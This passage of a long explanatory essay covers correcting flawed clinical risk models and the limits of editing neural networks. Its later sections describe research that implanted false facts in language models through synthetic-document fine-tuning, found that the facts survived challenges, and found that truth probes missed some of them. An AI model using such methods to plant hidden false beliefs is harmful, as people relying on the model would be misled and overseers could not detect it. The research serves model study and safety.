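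In Scotland, family doctors receive a score called SPARRA for each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission. Version 3 ran from 2013 to 2023 without retraining. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* presents version 4, which was trained on records from years when doctors could already see version 3 scores. If a high score led them to follow a patient more closely, whatever raised the score may look harmless in the new data. The old model would then have created an association like the asthma one. The developers propose showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which is slightly less accurate but avoids underestimating the risk for patients who avoided admission because the old score prompted closer care.

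SPARRA's remedy would stop the cycle in the pneumonia example. The higher of the original and retrained scores is 20% for asthmatics and 11.1% for the others, so asthmatics would keep their places. But the hospital would have to use the harmful model first to get the 20% score. The remedy preserves what an earlier model got right, but the first pneumonia model was already wrong because of what doctors had done before any model existed.

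### Finding out whether the model helps

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, try to correct the measured accuracy for the treatment that a model prompts. They took a published hospital model and simulated doctors acting on its alerts. The more often doctors intervened and the better the treatment worked, the further the AUC fell, although the model itself had not changed. Their correction for the share of alerts that are right is

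$$P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE(M)}{P(A)}$$

where $D$ is the bad outcome, $A$ is an alert and $CE(M)$ is the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the model caused. If 20% of patients trigger an alert, 10% of those have the outcome, and the model has lowered the overall rate by one percentage point, the corrected share is 0.10 + 0.01/0.20, or 15%. In simulations the corrected figures stayed close to the truth.

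The method requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect. It also assumes that a model changes care only for patients who trigger an alert, but the pneumonia model harms asthmatics, who don't trigger one. Even a perfect correction would only restore the AUC of 0.522 that the harmful model had before it was used.

Liley and colleagues suggest a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. This prevents the cycle, but it raises an ethical problem if the score is helping everyone else. It also would not correct the asthma rule. Doctors would treat the hold-out patients as they always have. 6.5% of the asthmatics among them would die, and a model retrained on this group would make the original mistake every time.

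The hold-out patients are more useful as a comparison group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend going further, with a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Comparing deaths between the two groups would distinguish the harmful model from the beneficial one, which the AUC cannot do.

Such a trial could still miss the harm if researchers looked only at the overall result. In the example, the unedited model raises mortality from 10.64% to 11.18%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial that randomized individual patients would need about 52,000 in each arm. Researchers could use the expert prior to decide which patients to analyze separately, in this case asthmatics. Their mortality rises from 6.5% to 20%, so about 95 asthmatics in each arm would be enough for the same chance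 of detecting the harm. Randomizing caregivers or whole hospitals would require more patients.

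## How often expert priors are right

Editing a model by hand improves it only if the expert knows something that isn't in the records, as the pneumonia doctors thought they did. Studies since at least the 1950s have found that professionals often make mistakes. Most of these studies concern judgments about single cases or beliefs about treatments, so they apply only partly to model editing.

### Clinicians against formulas

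In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between professionals and formulas. The tasks included predicting who would do well in training and which prisoners would break parole. The professionals judged each case as a whole, while the formulas combined recorded facts in the same way every time. In nearly all the comparisons, the formula did at least as well as the professionals.

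In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues compared professionals' predictions with those of formulas across 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and professionals in 6% to 16%. The professionals' experience made little difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview material.

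Doctors seem to do better against prediction rules in diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found few studies, but in those the rules were rarely superior to clinical judgment. Usually one missed fewer cases and the other raised fewer false alarms.

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that the professor has just broken a leg, you should ignore the formula because it has no input for broken legs. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to make such exceptions make too many.

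The asthma pattern looks like a broken-leg case that affects a whole dataset, because the doctors knew how hospitals treated asthmatics and the records had no field for it. But anyone can see a broken leg and agree that it would keep someone from going out for the evening, whereas the intensive-care explanation was a guess about how dozens of hospitals had treated their patients.

### Judges who override a risk score

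*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how well judges choose which algorithmic recommendations to override. It studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge saw two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, which the judge could ignore. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

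To tell whether the overrides helped, the team needed to know what detained defendants would have done if released. Nobody observes this, just as nobody observes how asthmatics in intensive care would have fared without it. But chance largely determined which judge a defendant got, so the team could estimate the missing outcomes by comparing judges who released different shares of similar defendants.

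They also had to separate judges' accuracy from their leniency. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared the misconduct among those 80 (missed court dates and new arrests) with the misconduct expected if the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. If a judge differed from the algorithm only in being more lenient, the two amounts would be the same.

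On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of its usual rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding it at random. These shares depend on the estimates for detained defendants. Under the most extreme assumptions about those defendants, the share of judges who did worse could range from 0% to 98%. But several other ways of making the estimates gave results similar to the main ones.

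Both groups of judges used the recorded facts in much the same way, but they differed in how they handled facts that the algorithm didn't use. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted when a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, and detained more low-risk people afterwards. The two groups had similar years of experience, so a court could not have used seniority to pick the judges who were good at overriding the algorithm.

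Evidence from medicine is mixed on whether doctors are right to depart from guidelines. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who found no measurable justification for most departures from guidelines for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

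### Accepted treatments that failed in trials

In the 1980s, many cardiologists prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs reduced the beats, so they expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the extra beats. It randomly assigned 755 of them to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 to a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported in 1991 that the drugs had increased deaths instead. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo.

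In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) counted how often established medical practices fail randomized trials. They examined 3,017 trials published between 2003 and 2017 (from 2011 in one of the journals). Of these, 1,644 tested something doctors already did, and in 396 of those (24%) the practice was no better than an older or lesser alternative. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of these reversals and were inconclusive on 109, and nobody had reviewed the remaining 78.

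One example is compression stockings for stroke patients. In one trial, blood clots formed in 10% of patients who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't, but 5% of those who wore them had side effects, compared with 1% of those who didn't. In another trial, people on a weight-loss programme lost 3.5 kg with a wearable activity tracker and 5.9 kg without one.

The rate was lower in cancer medicine. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

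Neither figure measures how often medical beliefs in general are wrong, because researchers tend to run trials where they already have doubts. Nobody would randomize patients to test whether surgeons should stop heavy bleeding, for example. In addition, most reversals show that a practice doesn't help, which is a milder error than getting the direction of its effect wrong, as the cardiologists did.

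### How much of this applies to editing a model

Studies comparing clinicians with formulas score both against outcomes after any treatment. If a doctor recognizes that an asthmatic is in danger and then prevents the death, the doctor gets a worse score for having predicted it. In the invented pneumonia example, a doctor who knew the untreated risks exactly would have seemed worse than chance. These studies are therefore weak evidence about whether experts understand untreated risk. They are better evidence for tasks like parole, where the prediction affects the outcome less.

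Overriding one case also differs from editing a curve. A judge may know something about the defendant that the algorithm lacks, while an editor has no extra information about any particular patient but may know how the data came about. A bad edit affects more people than a bad override, because it applies to every patient with asthma at every hospital that uses the model. But an edit is made only once, so a hospital can have several people examine it, whereas the bail hearings generally lasted less than five minutes.

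The medical reversals are about treatments, so they bear less directly on the belief that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, which is about a risk factor. Researchers can't test that belief directly in a trial, because they can't assign people to have asthma. The reversals are more relevant to the doctors' explanation, which depends on intensive care having saved lives. Critical care accounted for 45 of the 396 reversals.

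So a hospital shouldn't take either 24% or 90% as the chance that an edit is wrong, but the evidence shows that confidence and seniority are poor reasons to trust an edit. An expert who proposes an edit should have to name the fact the model lacks, as someone can in the broken-leg case.

### Experts prefer rules they already believe

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, trained a program to recognize early dementia from patients' age, education and answers to two memory tests. Its rules sometimes counted mistakes as a sign of health. One rule classed patients as normal if they were over 86 and needed more than two repetitions before they could recite an address. On average, a list of rules contained 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 had the relationship with dementia backwards.

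The team then barred the program from using such conditions. Accuracy was 90.7% with the constraints and 90.6% without them. Reversing all the constraints reduced it to 88.1%. This tests the experts' directions more cleanly than the same check would for asthma and pneumonia, because the outcome was whether the patient had dementia at the time, which treatment had little opportunity to distort. The experts were evidently right on the whole, though testing all the constraints together can't show that each one was right.

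Two neurologists rated 16 rule lists of each kind from 0 to 10 for how willing they would be to follow them. The first, who had worked on the project for a year and knew its aim, gave average ratings of 3.25 to the unconstrained lists and 5.56 to the constrained ones. The second, who had no connection with the project, gave much lower averages of 0.25 and 2.38. For both, the number of conditions that pointed the wrong way mattered more than the length of the list.

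The team's follow-up study, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), added a second problem, assessing the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate as the unconstrained ones, and experts were on average more willing to use them. Vallon and colleagues found no preference for constrained models in their prostate cancer survey, but their clinicians saw charts for individual patients, not the rules.

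Doctors' preferences matter in practice because a model they refuse to use helps nobody, but they don't show that the preferred rules are true. A neurologist who marks down every rule that violates prior knowledge would also mark down a real discovery that did so, and a cardiologist in 1985 would presumably have preferred a model in which the antiarrhythmic drugs lowered the risk of death. Pazzani and colleagues accept this, writing that they could tolerate violations if accuracy required them and that explaining such violations might lead to new insights.

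### Asthma and mortality in later studies

The expert prior about asthma has had a mixed record since the pneumonia project. In *Asthma and severe acute respiratory infections*, Castro, Leiva and colleagues (2025) analysed 415,711 Brazilian patients from 2022. After adjustment, the odds of death with asthma were about 0.31 times the odds without it. The association was weaker at ages 19 to 29 (0.69) and in the oldest group (0.72).

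*Differences between asthmatics and non-asthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, 2012) reports on 1,520 patients in 75 British hospitals during the 2009 flu pandemic. Of the patients with asthma, 11.2% died or needed intensive care, compared with 19.8% of those without it.

Other studies found little or no difference. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* pooled seven studies of 10,136 Covid-19 patients and found an odds ratio of 0.87 for death with asthma, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 1.10. In the Spanish data, *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* found lower mortality with asthma among patients aged 60 and over, but no clear reduction among younger patients.

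Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues followed 4,079 pneumonia patients over 12 years in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, the study closest to the original question. Mortality was similar with and without asthma. The asthmatic patients were nine years younger on average, so one might have expected their mortality to be lower. But there were only 139 of them, too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

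There are at least four explanations for the lower mortality where it does appear.

In the British flu data, asthmatics were little more than half as likely as other patients to die or need intensive care, so extra intensive care can't have protected them. The doctors' account that extra care protects asthmatics fits Italian Covid-19 patients better. In *COPD, but Not Asthma, Is Associated with Worse Outcomes in COVID-19*, 17.9% of asthmatics and 9.5% of other patients needed a ventilator, but mortality did not differ between the groups.

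Many asthmatics already take steroids, and hospitals give steroids to them more often than to other patients. Among American flu patients in 2009, 61% of those with asthma received steroids by mouth or drip, compared with 29% of the others, according to *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection*. The two groups received antiviral drugs at about the same rate. Myles and colleagues concluded that steroid use before admission contributed to asthmatics' better outcomes, but they saw the benefit only in asthmatics. Terraneo and colleagues found that long-term use of inhaled steroids made no difference among their asthmatic patients.

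**Biology.** Zein, Love and Erzurum (2017) suggest in *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality* that an overactive immune system may clear infections faster. Vaccination alone could make asthma look protective, so they used American hospital data from before and after 2008, when health authorities began recommending a pneumococcal vaccine for asthmatics. *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* reports that mice with an asthma-like condition were more likely to survive infection with both influenza and pneumococcus. Hospital care can't explain a result in mice, but the result may not hold for people.

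Doctors may admit asthmatics with milder infections than other patients, so that asthmatics in hospital are less ill to begin with. Myles and colleagues argue against this because asthmatics had pneumonia on admission as often as other patients and were more likely to have severe breathing trouble. But asthma itself causes breathing trouble, so a breathless asthmatic may have a milder infection than a breathless patient without asthma. *Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality* looked outside hospitals, at a national cohort, and found that asthmatics had about twice the respiratory mortality of other people, even when they had no pneumonia. That figure also reflects how often people fall ill, so it doesn't contradict the hospital studies.

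### Has anyone tested the intensive-care explanation?

None of these studies tests the doctors' explanation directly. A direct test would need hospital records from the late 1980s that show how ill each patient was on arrival and, unlike the project's database, who went to intensive care.

Two studies come close to testing the doctors' explanation. Castro and colleagues included intensive care as an input, and asthma was still associated with much lower mortality. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers only patients in intensive care, and those with stable asthma still died less often. Both results seem to count against that explanation, but a difference in admission policy could also produce them.

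Suppose 300 patients with asthma and 300 equally ill patients without it arrive at a hospital. Neither asthma nor intensive care affects their survival, but doctors send the patients with asthma to intensive care sooner.

| Severity on arrival | Patients in each group | Deaths in each group | Where asthmatics go | Where others go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 2 | Ward | Ward |
| Moderate | 100 | 10 | Intensive care | Ward |
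| Severe | 100 | 30 | Intensive care | Intensive care |

In intensive care, 40 of 200 asthmatics die (20%), compared with 30 of 100 others (30%). On the ward, 2 of 100 asthmatics die (2%), compared with 12 of 200 others (6%). Asthma looks protective in both places, although overall 14% of asthmatics and 14% of others die. Comparing patients within intensive care, or adjusting for admission to it, therefore can't show whether asthma is protective unless the records also include how ill patients were on arrival.

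The doctors' explanation and the prior behind it are both still conjectures. If medication or biology accounts for much of the pattern, asthmatics might not be at higher risk even without intensive care. This is a reason to prefer setting the asthma term to zero over changing it to raise predicted risk, at least until someone has better data.

### When more data should change an expert's mind

Bayesian statistics gives a rule for combining a prior belief with data. Let $\theta$ be the true difference in untreated risk between asthmatics and others, in log odds. Say an expert expects it to be about $\mu = 0.6$, give or take $\tau = 0.35$ (one standard deviation), which amounts to being 96% sure that asthma raises the risk. The records show a difference $d$, with a standard error $s$ that reflects chance. They may also contain a distortion, from care for example, which the expert expects to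 be about $m$, give or take $v$. If all these uncertainties follow normal curves, the expert's new estimate is a weighted average:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\mu/\tau^2 + (d-m)/(s^2+v^2)}{1/\tau^2 + 1/(s^2+v^2)}$$

Adding patients reduces $s$ but does not change $v$. In the invented example, $d$ is -0.59, and $s$ is 0.13 with 10,000 patients. The table shows how sure the expert should be that asthma raises untreated risk if larger or smaller samples showed the same difference.

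| Patients | No distortion ($m = 0$, $v = 0$) | Distortion in an unknown direction ($m = 0$, $v = 0.6$) | Care probably makes asthma look safer ($m = -0.8$, $v = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 89% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 85% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0% | 84% | 95% |

Data from 10,000 patients are plenty to overturn a confident expert's view when the only doubt is whether a pattern arose by chance. But a larger sample hardly helps to settle what caused the pattern, even if it grows from a thousand patients to a million.

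An expert could also use the reasoning in the last column to keep a false belief forever, by always supposing that something distorted the records. The values of $m$ and $v$ therefore need independent support, such as patients' charts that show who received intensive care. Random assignment is even better because it brings $v$ close to zero. A cardiologist whose prior had the same numbers as above but the opposite sign would have been 96% sure that the antiarrhythmic drugs saved lives. The results from the 1,498 patients in CAST should have reduced that to about 1%.

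In mathematics, a surprising result from a model can be much easier to settle. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among $n$ points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows hardly faster than $n$ (no faster than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero). Most specialists believed it, but in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Because they could check each step, they didn't need to trust the model or weigh its result against what specialists had believed.

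A clinical association has no such steps. Anyone can recount the pneumonia records and confirm that asthmatics died less often than other patients, and the doctors did not dispute this. They disputed what would happen to asthmatics who were sent home, and the records contain no such patients.

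## Whether edits to large neural networks hold

An edit to a GAM is easy to find and check because the asthma term is a single curve (plus any pair terms). A model that reads doctors' notes or X-rays would probably be a large neural network, in which changing one association is much harder. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have tested two methods. One is to switch off whatever a person judges irrelevant to the task, and the other is to overwrite a fact. The experiments below used biographies, photographs, invented facts and programming tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about medical models.

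### Why a network has no asthma weight

Even in the small invented network from the section on monotone constraints, correcting one score can change another. In the faulty version, one hidden unit with a negative weight makes asthma lower the score of a patient who is breathing normally. Removing that unit returns this patient's score from -2.2 to -2.0, as intended. But it also changes the score of an asthmatic who is breathing fast from -1.4 to -1.0, although nobody had found fault with that score. Asthma acts through four weights in this network, and two of them also carry the effect of fast breathing.

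The editor could instead cut both connections from the asthma input, which has the same effect as recording that no patient has asthma. A network that reads text has no single input for asthma. One note may name asthma, while another mentions only an inhaler or a wheeze, and the network turns all these words into activations, the numbers that its neurons pass on.

A single neuron rarely stands for a single concept. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, describe the usual explanation, called superposition: a limited number of neurons encode a much larger number of concepts, so the codes overlap. For example, two neurons could encode three conditions like this:

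| Condition | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1 | 0 |
| Chest pain | -0.5 | 0.87 |
| Pregnancy | -0.5 | -0.87 |

A patient with two conditions gets the sum of the two conditions' codes. Neuron 1 looks like the asthma neuron, so an editor might set it to zero to remove asthma. But a pregnant patient with chest pain has the code (-1, 0). The edit changes this to (0, 0), the code for a patient with none of the three conditions, so an edit meant only for asthma also erases pregnancy and chest pain.

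### Switching off features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, edit directions in the activations instead of neurons. To find them, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations $x$ of the first as a sum of a few parts:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present. In any given text, $f_i(x)$ is zero for most features. The constant $b$ is the same for every text, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the autoencoder doesn't capture, which was 1% to 15% of the variance. The autoencoder has 64 times as many features as there are numbers in $x$, so each feature can stand for something fairly specific.

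Switching a feature off means setting its $f_i$ to zero. If an autoencoder had found the three directions in the two-neuron example, switching off asthma would change the code only for patients with asthma. The pregnant patient with chest pain would keep the code (-1, 0).

Marks and colleagues use this in an editing method called SHIFT, which they tested on short professional biographies. A classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, had to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. Sorting people by gender would therefore give a perfect score, and nothing in the data showed that profession was the intended target.

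The team first measured how much the classifier relied on each feature:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x)$$

Here $m$ is the classifier's error on a biography, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If the error rises sharply when feature $i$ is off, the classifier was relying on that feature. Computing this rise exactly for every feature would take too long, so the team estimated it from gradients.

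This left 67 features. For each one, the researchers read the passages of general text where it was most active and looked at which words became more or less likely when it was off. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in women's biographies, and switched off all 55. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biographies with those features still off.

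They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the answer matched the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%. The last column shows the accuracy on profession in the group where it was lowest.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
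| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features off, chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier relied mostly on gender. SHIFT removed nearly all of that reliance, and after retraining, the classifier was about as good as one trained on balanced data. Choosing features by the researchers' judgment of what they meant worked as well as choosing them with the gender labels, and better for the worst-performing group.

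Somewhat surprisingly, the classifier did not relearn gender when it was retrained. Gender still predicted the label perfectly in those biographies, so the classifier could have relearned it from the remaining features, as a pneumonia model can relearn asthma from inhaler ownership. The team had presumably found most of the features that carried gender.

The researchers also tried to judge neurons the same way but gave up because they could make sense of almost none of them. In a separate test on grammar, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

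### Later tests and successors

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test, with a language model judging the features instead of a person. They score an edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

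where $A$ is accuracy on the intended task and the ideal classifier is one trained directly on the intended label. By this measure, the original SHIFT edit scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, before retraining. The method also worked on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, and on a second dataset, of Amazon reviews.

The automatic judge did less well. Its agreement with human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it often missed features related to a concept. But autoencoders that scored well with the judge also tended to score well without it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend a faster version without the judge, which picks the features most useful for predicting gender. This version needs gender labels, so it can't find a pattern that nobody has thought to label.

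An autoencoder may also lack a feature for a concept that seldom appears in its training text. Muhamed and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion words or word fragments could take a billion features. They address this by training the autoencoder further on text from the relevant field. When they used this method in SHIFT, accuracy in the worst group of biographies rose by 12.5%, although they chose the features using gender labels rather than by inspecting the features. A hospital could face the same problem with rare combinations such as pregnancy and pneumonia, which worried the researchers in the 1990s.

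Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept while the network is learning a new task. If $v$ is the concept's direction, with length 1, each training step uses the activations

$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

so the network can't learn to rely on that direction. One of their tests used a narrow training task that normally leads language models to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ablation made such answers about ten times rarer without reducing performance on the task itself. The method resembles dropping the asthma feature before training, and it has the same weakness, since the network may find the information in another direction.

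In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) search automatically for suspicious associations in networks that classify images. They estimate from the weights how strongly one concept feeds into another, and multiply this by how often the two are active together. To check the estimates, they switched off the ten highest-ranked concepts for each of 50 kinds of object. The accuracy of one network, CLIP, dropped from 60% to 22%, while switching off random concepts did not reduce it. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds usually indicate the type of bird, their corrections beat earlier methods by 11.0%.

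A tool like this might flag a strong link between asthma and survival before any doctor suspected it, but it couldn't show whether the link came from medication, milder infections or hospital care.

### Gender is irrelevant by definition

Whether someone is a nurse doesn't depend on gender, so gender should contribute nothing to the biography classifier's prediction. The researchers knew this from the definition of the task, without any data. Asthma, however, may well affect a pneumonia patient's untreated risk, and nobody knows by how much. A reviewer who followed SHIFT's rule of switching off only irrelevant features would have to leave the asthma feature on.

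The pneumonia model gets the direction of asthma's effect wrong, and SHIFT can only switch features off. At best, it would match deleting the asthma term from a GAM, which can still lead to more deaths than leaving the decision to doctors. An editor could in principle multiply the feature by a number other than zero, but choosing that number requires the same knowledge as redrawing the curve.

Separate features for asthma as a lung disease and asthma as a reason for prompt care might help, because a reviewer could then switch off only the second. There is little reason to expect a network to separate the two if its training records don't show who got intensive care.

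Marks and colleagues could also confirm that their edit worked, because they had correctly labeled biographies of male nurses and female professors. On biographies like those in the training data, the original classifier would have looked at least as good as the corrected one. The equivalent for pneumonia would be records from a hospital that gave asthmatics and other patients the same care. If a developer had such records, training on them would be simpler than editing the model.

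### What would a correct edit be?

The alternative is to change a fact that a language model has learned, which researchers call knowledge editing. A typical edit replaces one answer, such as the name of a singer's latest album, with another. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that it is often unclear what the model's other answers should be after an edit, and they list twelve open problems.

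One difficulty with editing a model is that a new fact can be consistent with many different states of the world. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could infer that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. Similarly, "asthma does not make pneumonia safer" is true whether asthma makes no difference or doubles the risk, and it doesn't explain the low death rate in the records. If the explanation is intensive care, the model should probably also raise its risk estimates for other conditions that alarm doctors, but not if the explanation is steroids.

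The size of such a knock-on change may be unclear even when its direction is clear. Hase and colleagues point out that learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. The right answer also depends on the probabilities the model assigned before the edit, just as the expert in the previous section needed a view about distortion in the records before learning anything from them. And an edit usually states a claim without the source or evidence a person would use to decide how far to trust it.

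A language model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 80%, or by writing "I am 80% sure" every time. An edit to one of these may leave the other unchanged, so a hospital that edited a model's written statements about asthma would still have to check the risk score.

Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs to edit. A model may imitate many speakers who disagree, or store text much as a database does. Even if it has beliefs, they see no obvious reason why a few training steps on one sentence should make it revise its other beliefs rationally.

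### A test against an ideal reasoner

To measure the problem, Hase and colleagues built a simplified world in which the right answer is known. They generated 204 million tokens (words or parts of words) of simple sentences about people and things, using names and properties from the database Wikidata. Some properties made others more likely. For instance, where a person studied affected that person's probable occupation. They trained a small language model on this text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, to calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude after each edit:

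$$P(\text{job}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\,P(\text{school})$$

Suppose 10% of school A's graduates and 60% of school B's are politicians, and the reasoner is 95% sure that someone went to A and 5% sure they went to B. The probability that this person is a politician is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 12.5%. If an edit swaps the 95% and the 5%, that probability should rise to 57.5%.

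The researchers made each edit by briefly training the model on the new fact and updating only a limited set of weights, an approach that earlier work had found competitive with the best editing methods. The table shows the edits that would also change the ideal reasoner's answer to a related question about the same person or thing. Accuracy means agreement with the ideal reasoner.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
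|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The related fact that should change too | 97% | 1% |
| The same two questions about someone or something else | 91% and 98% | 90% and 98% |

The edit always succeeded and did almost no damage elsewhere, but the model hardly ever drew the conclusion that should have followed. In one example, the edit changed which university a woman had attended. In this world, that made her most likely a politician, but the model still gave her occupation as Hollywood producer. It also gave a low probability to the statement that the edited sentence was true.

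The model had only 83 million parameters and was poor at logic even before the edits, so larger models may do better. The result is still worrying for clinical models, because someone who checked only the edited fact and some unrelated ones would have concluded that the edits were nearly perfect.

### How deeply an implanted fact holds

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran a broader test on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They tried to implant 24 false facts in four classes of plausibility:

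| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Events before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious errors | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

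They compared three methods. For prompting, another language model wrote 20 persuasive instructions for each fact, and they used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which calculates a change to specific weights so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. The third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on invented news articles, textbooks and papers in which the fact is true. They used 40,000 such documents per fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

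These researchers say a model believes a claim if it behaves in many situations as if the claim were true. One of their false facts was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. To see whether a fact affected other answers, they gave the model tasks that did not mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a bakery, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Facts implanted by prompting or with synthetic documents usually passed these tests, except for some egregious ones. Direct editing did badly, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest, which agrees with what Hase and colleagues found in their small model.

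The team then challenged the implanted facts. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second language model argue against the fact over four turns. The effect of prompting largely disappeared, but facts implanted through synthetic documents mostly survived, and the model sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Allowing up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning also brought no consistent improvement in a test of six facts on another model, Qwen3-32B. In one answer, the model wrote that 350°F is the common advice but chose 450°F.

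Edits that implanted egregiously false facts were brittle even when made with synthetic documents. The edit that taught a model the false law of gravity seemed to hold on some questions but not others. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Finally, Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations. Ordinary probes classified most of the facts implanted by prompts or synthetic documents as true, and the correct facts as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the team trained probes on other implanted facts, both true and false, to look for any difference between the two. Among the facts implanted with synthetic documents, these probes failed to detect all those about events after the training data and three of the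 five about earlier events, but detected the less plausible ones. The probes may have detected these because synthetic documents contain more words of surprise than normal text, so the result doesn't prove that the model represents a detected fact as false.

Synthetic documents could probably implant the claim "Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous", because it is plausible and many doctors accept it. But the method's success depended on how plausible a claim sounded, and all 24 claims in the main tests were false. It could have implanted the cardiologists' belief in antiarrhythmic drugs just as easily. A wrong edit to a GAM at least stays visible as a curve, while a plausible falsehood in a language model might go undetected both by doctors who question the model and by probes that examine it.

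### False facts in the prompt

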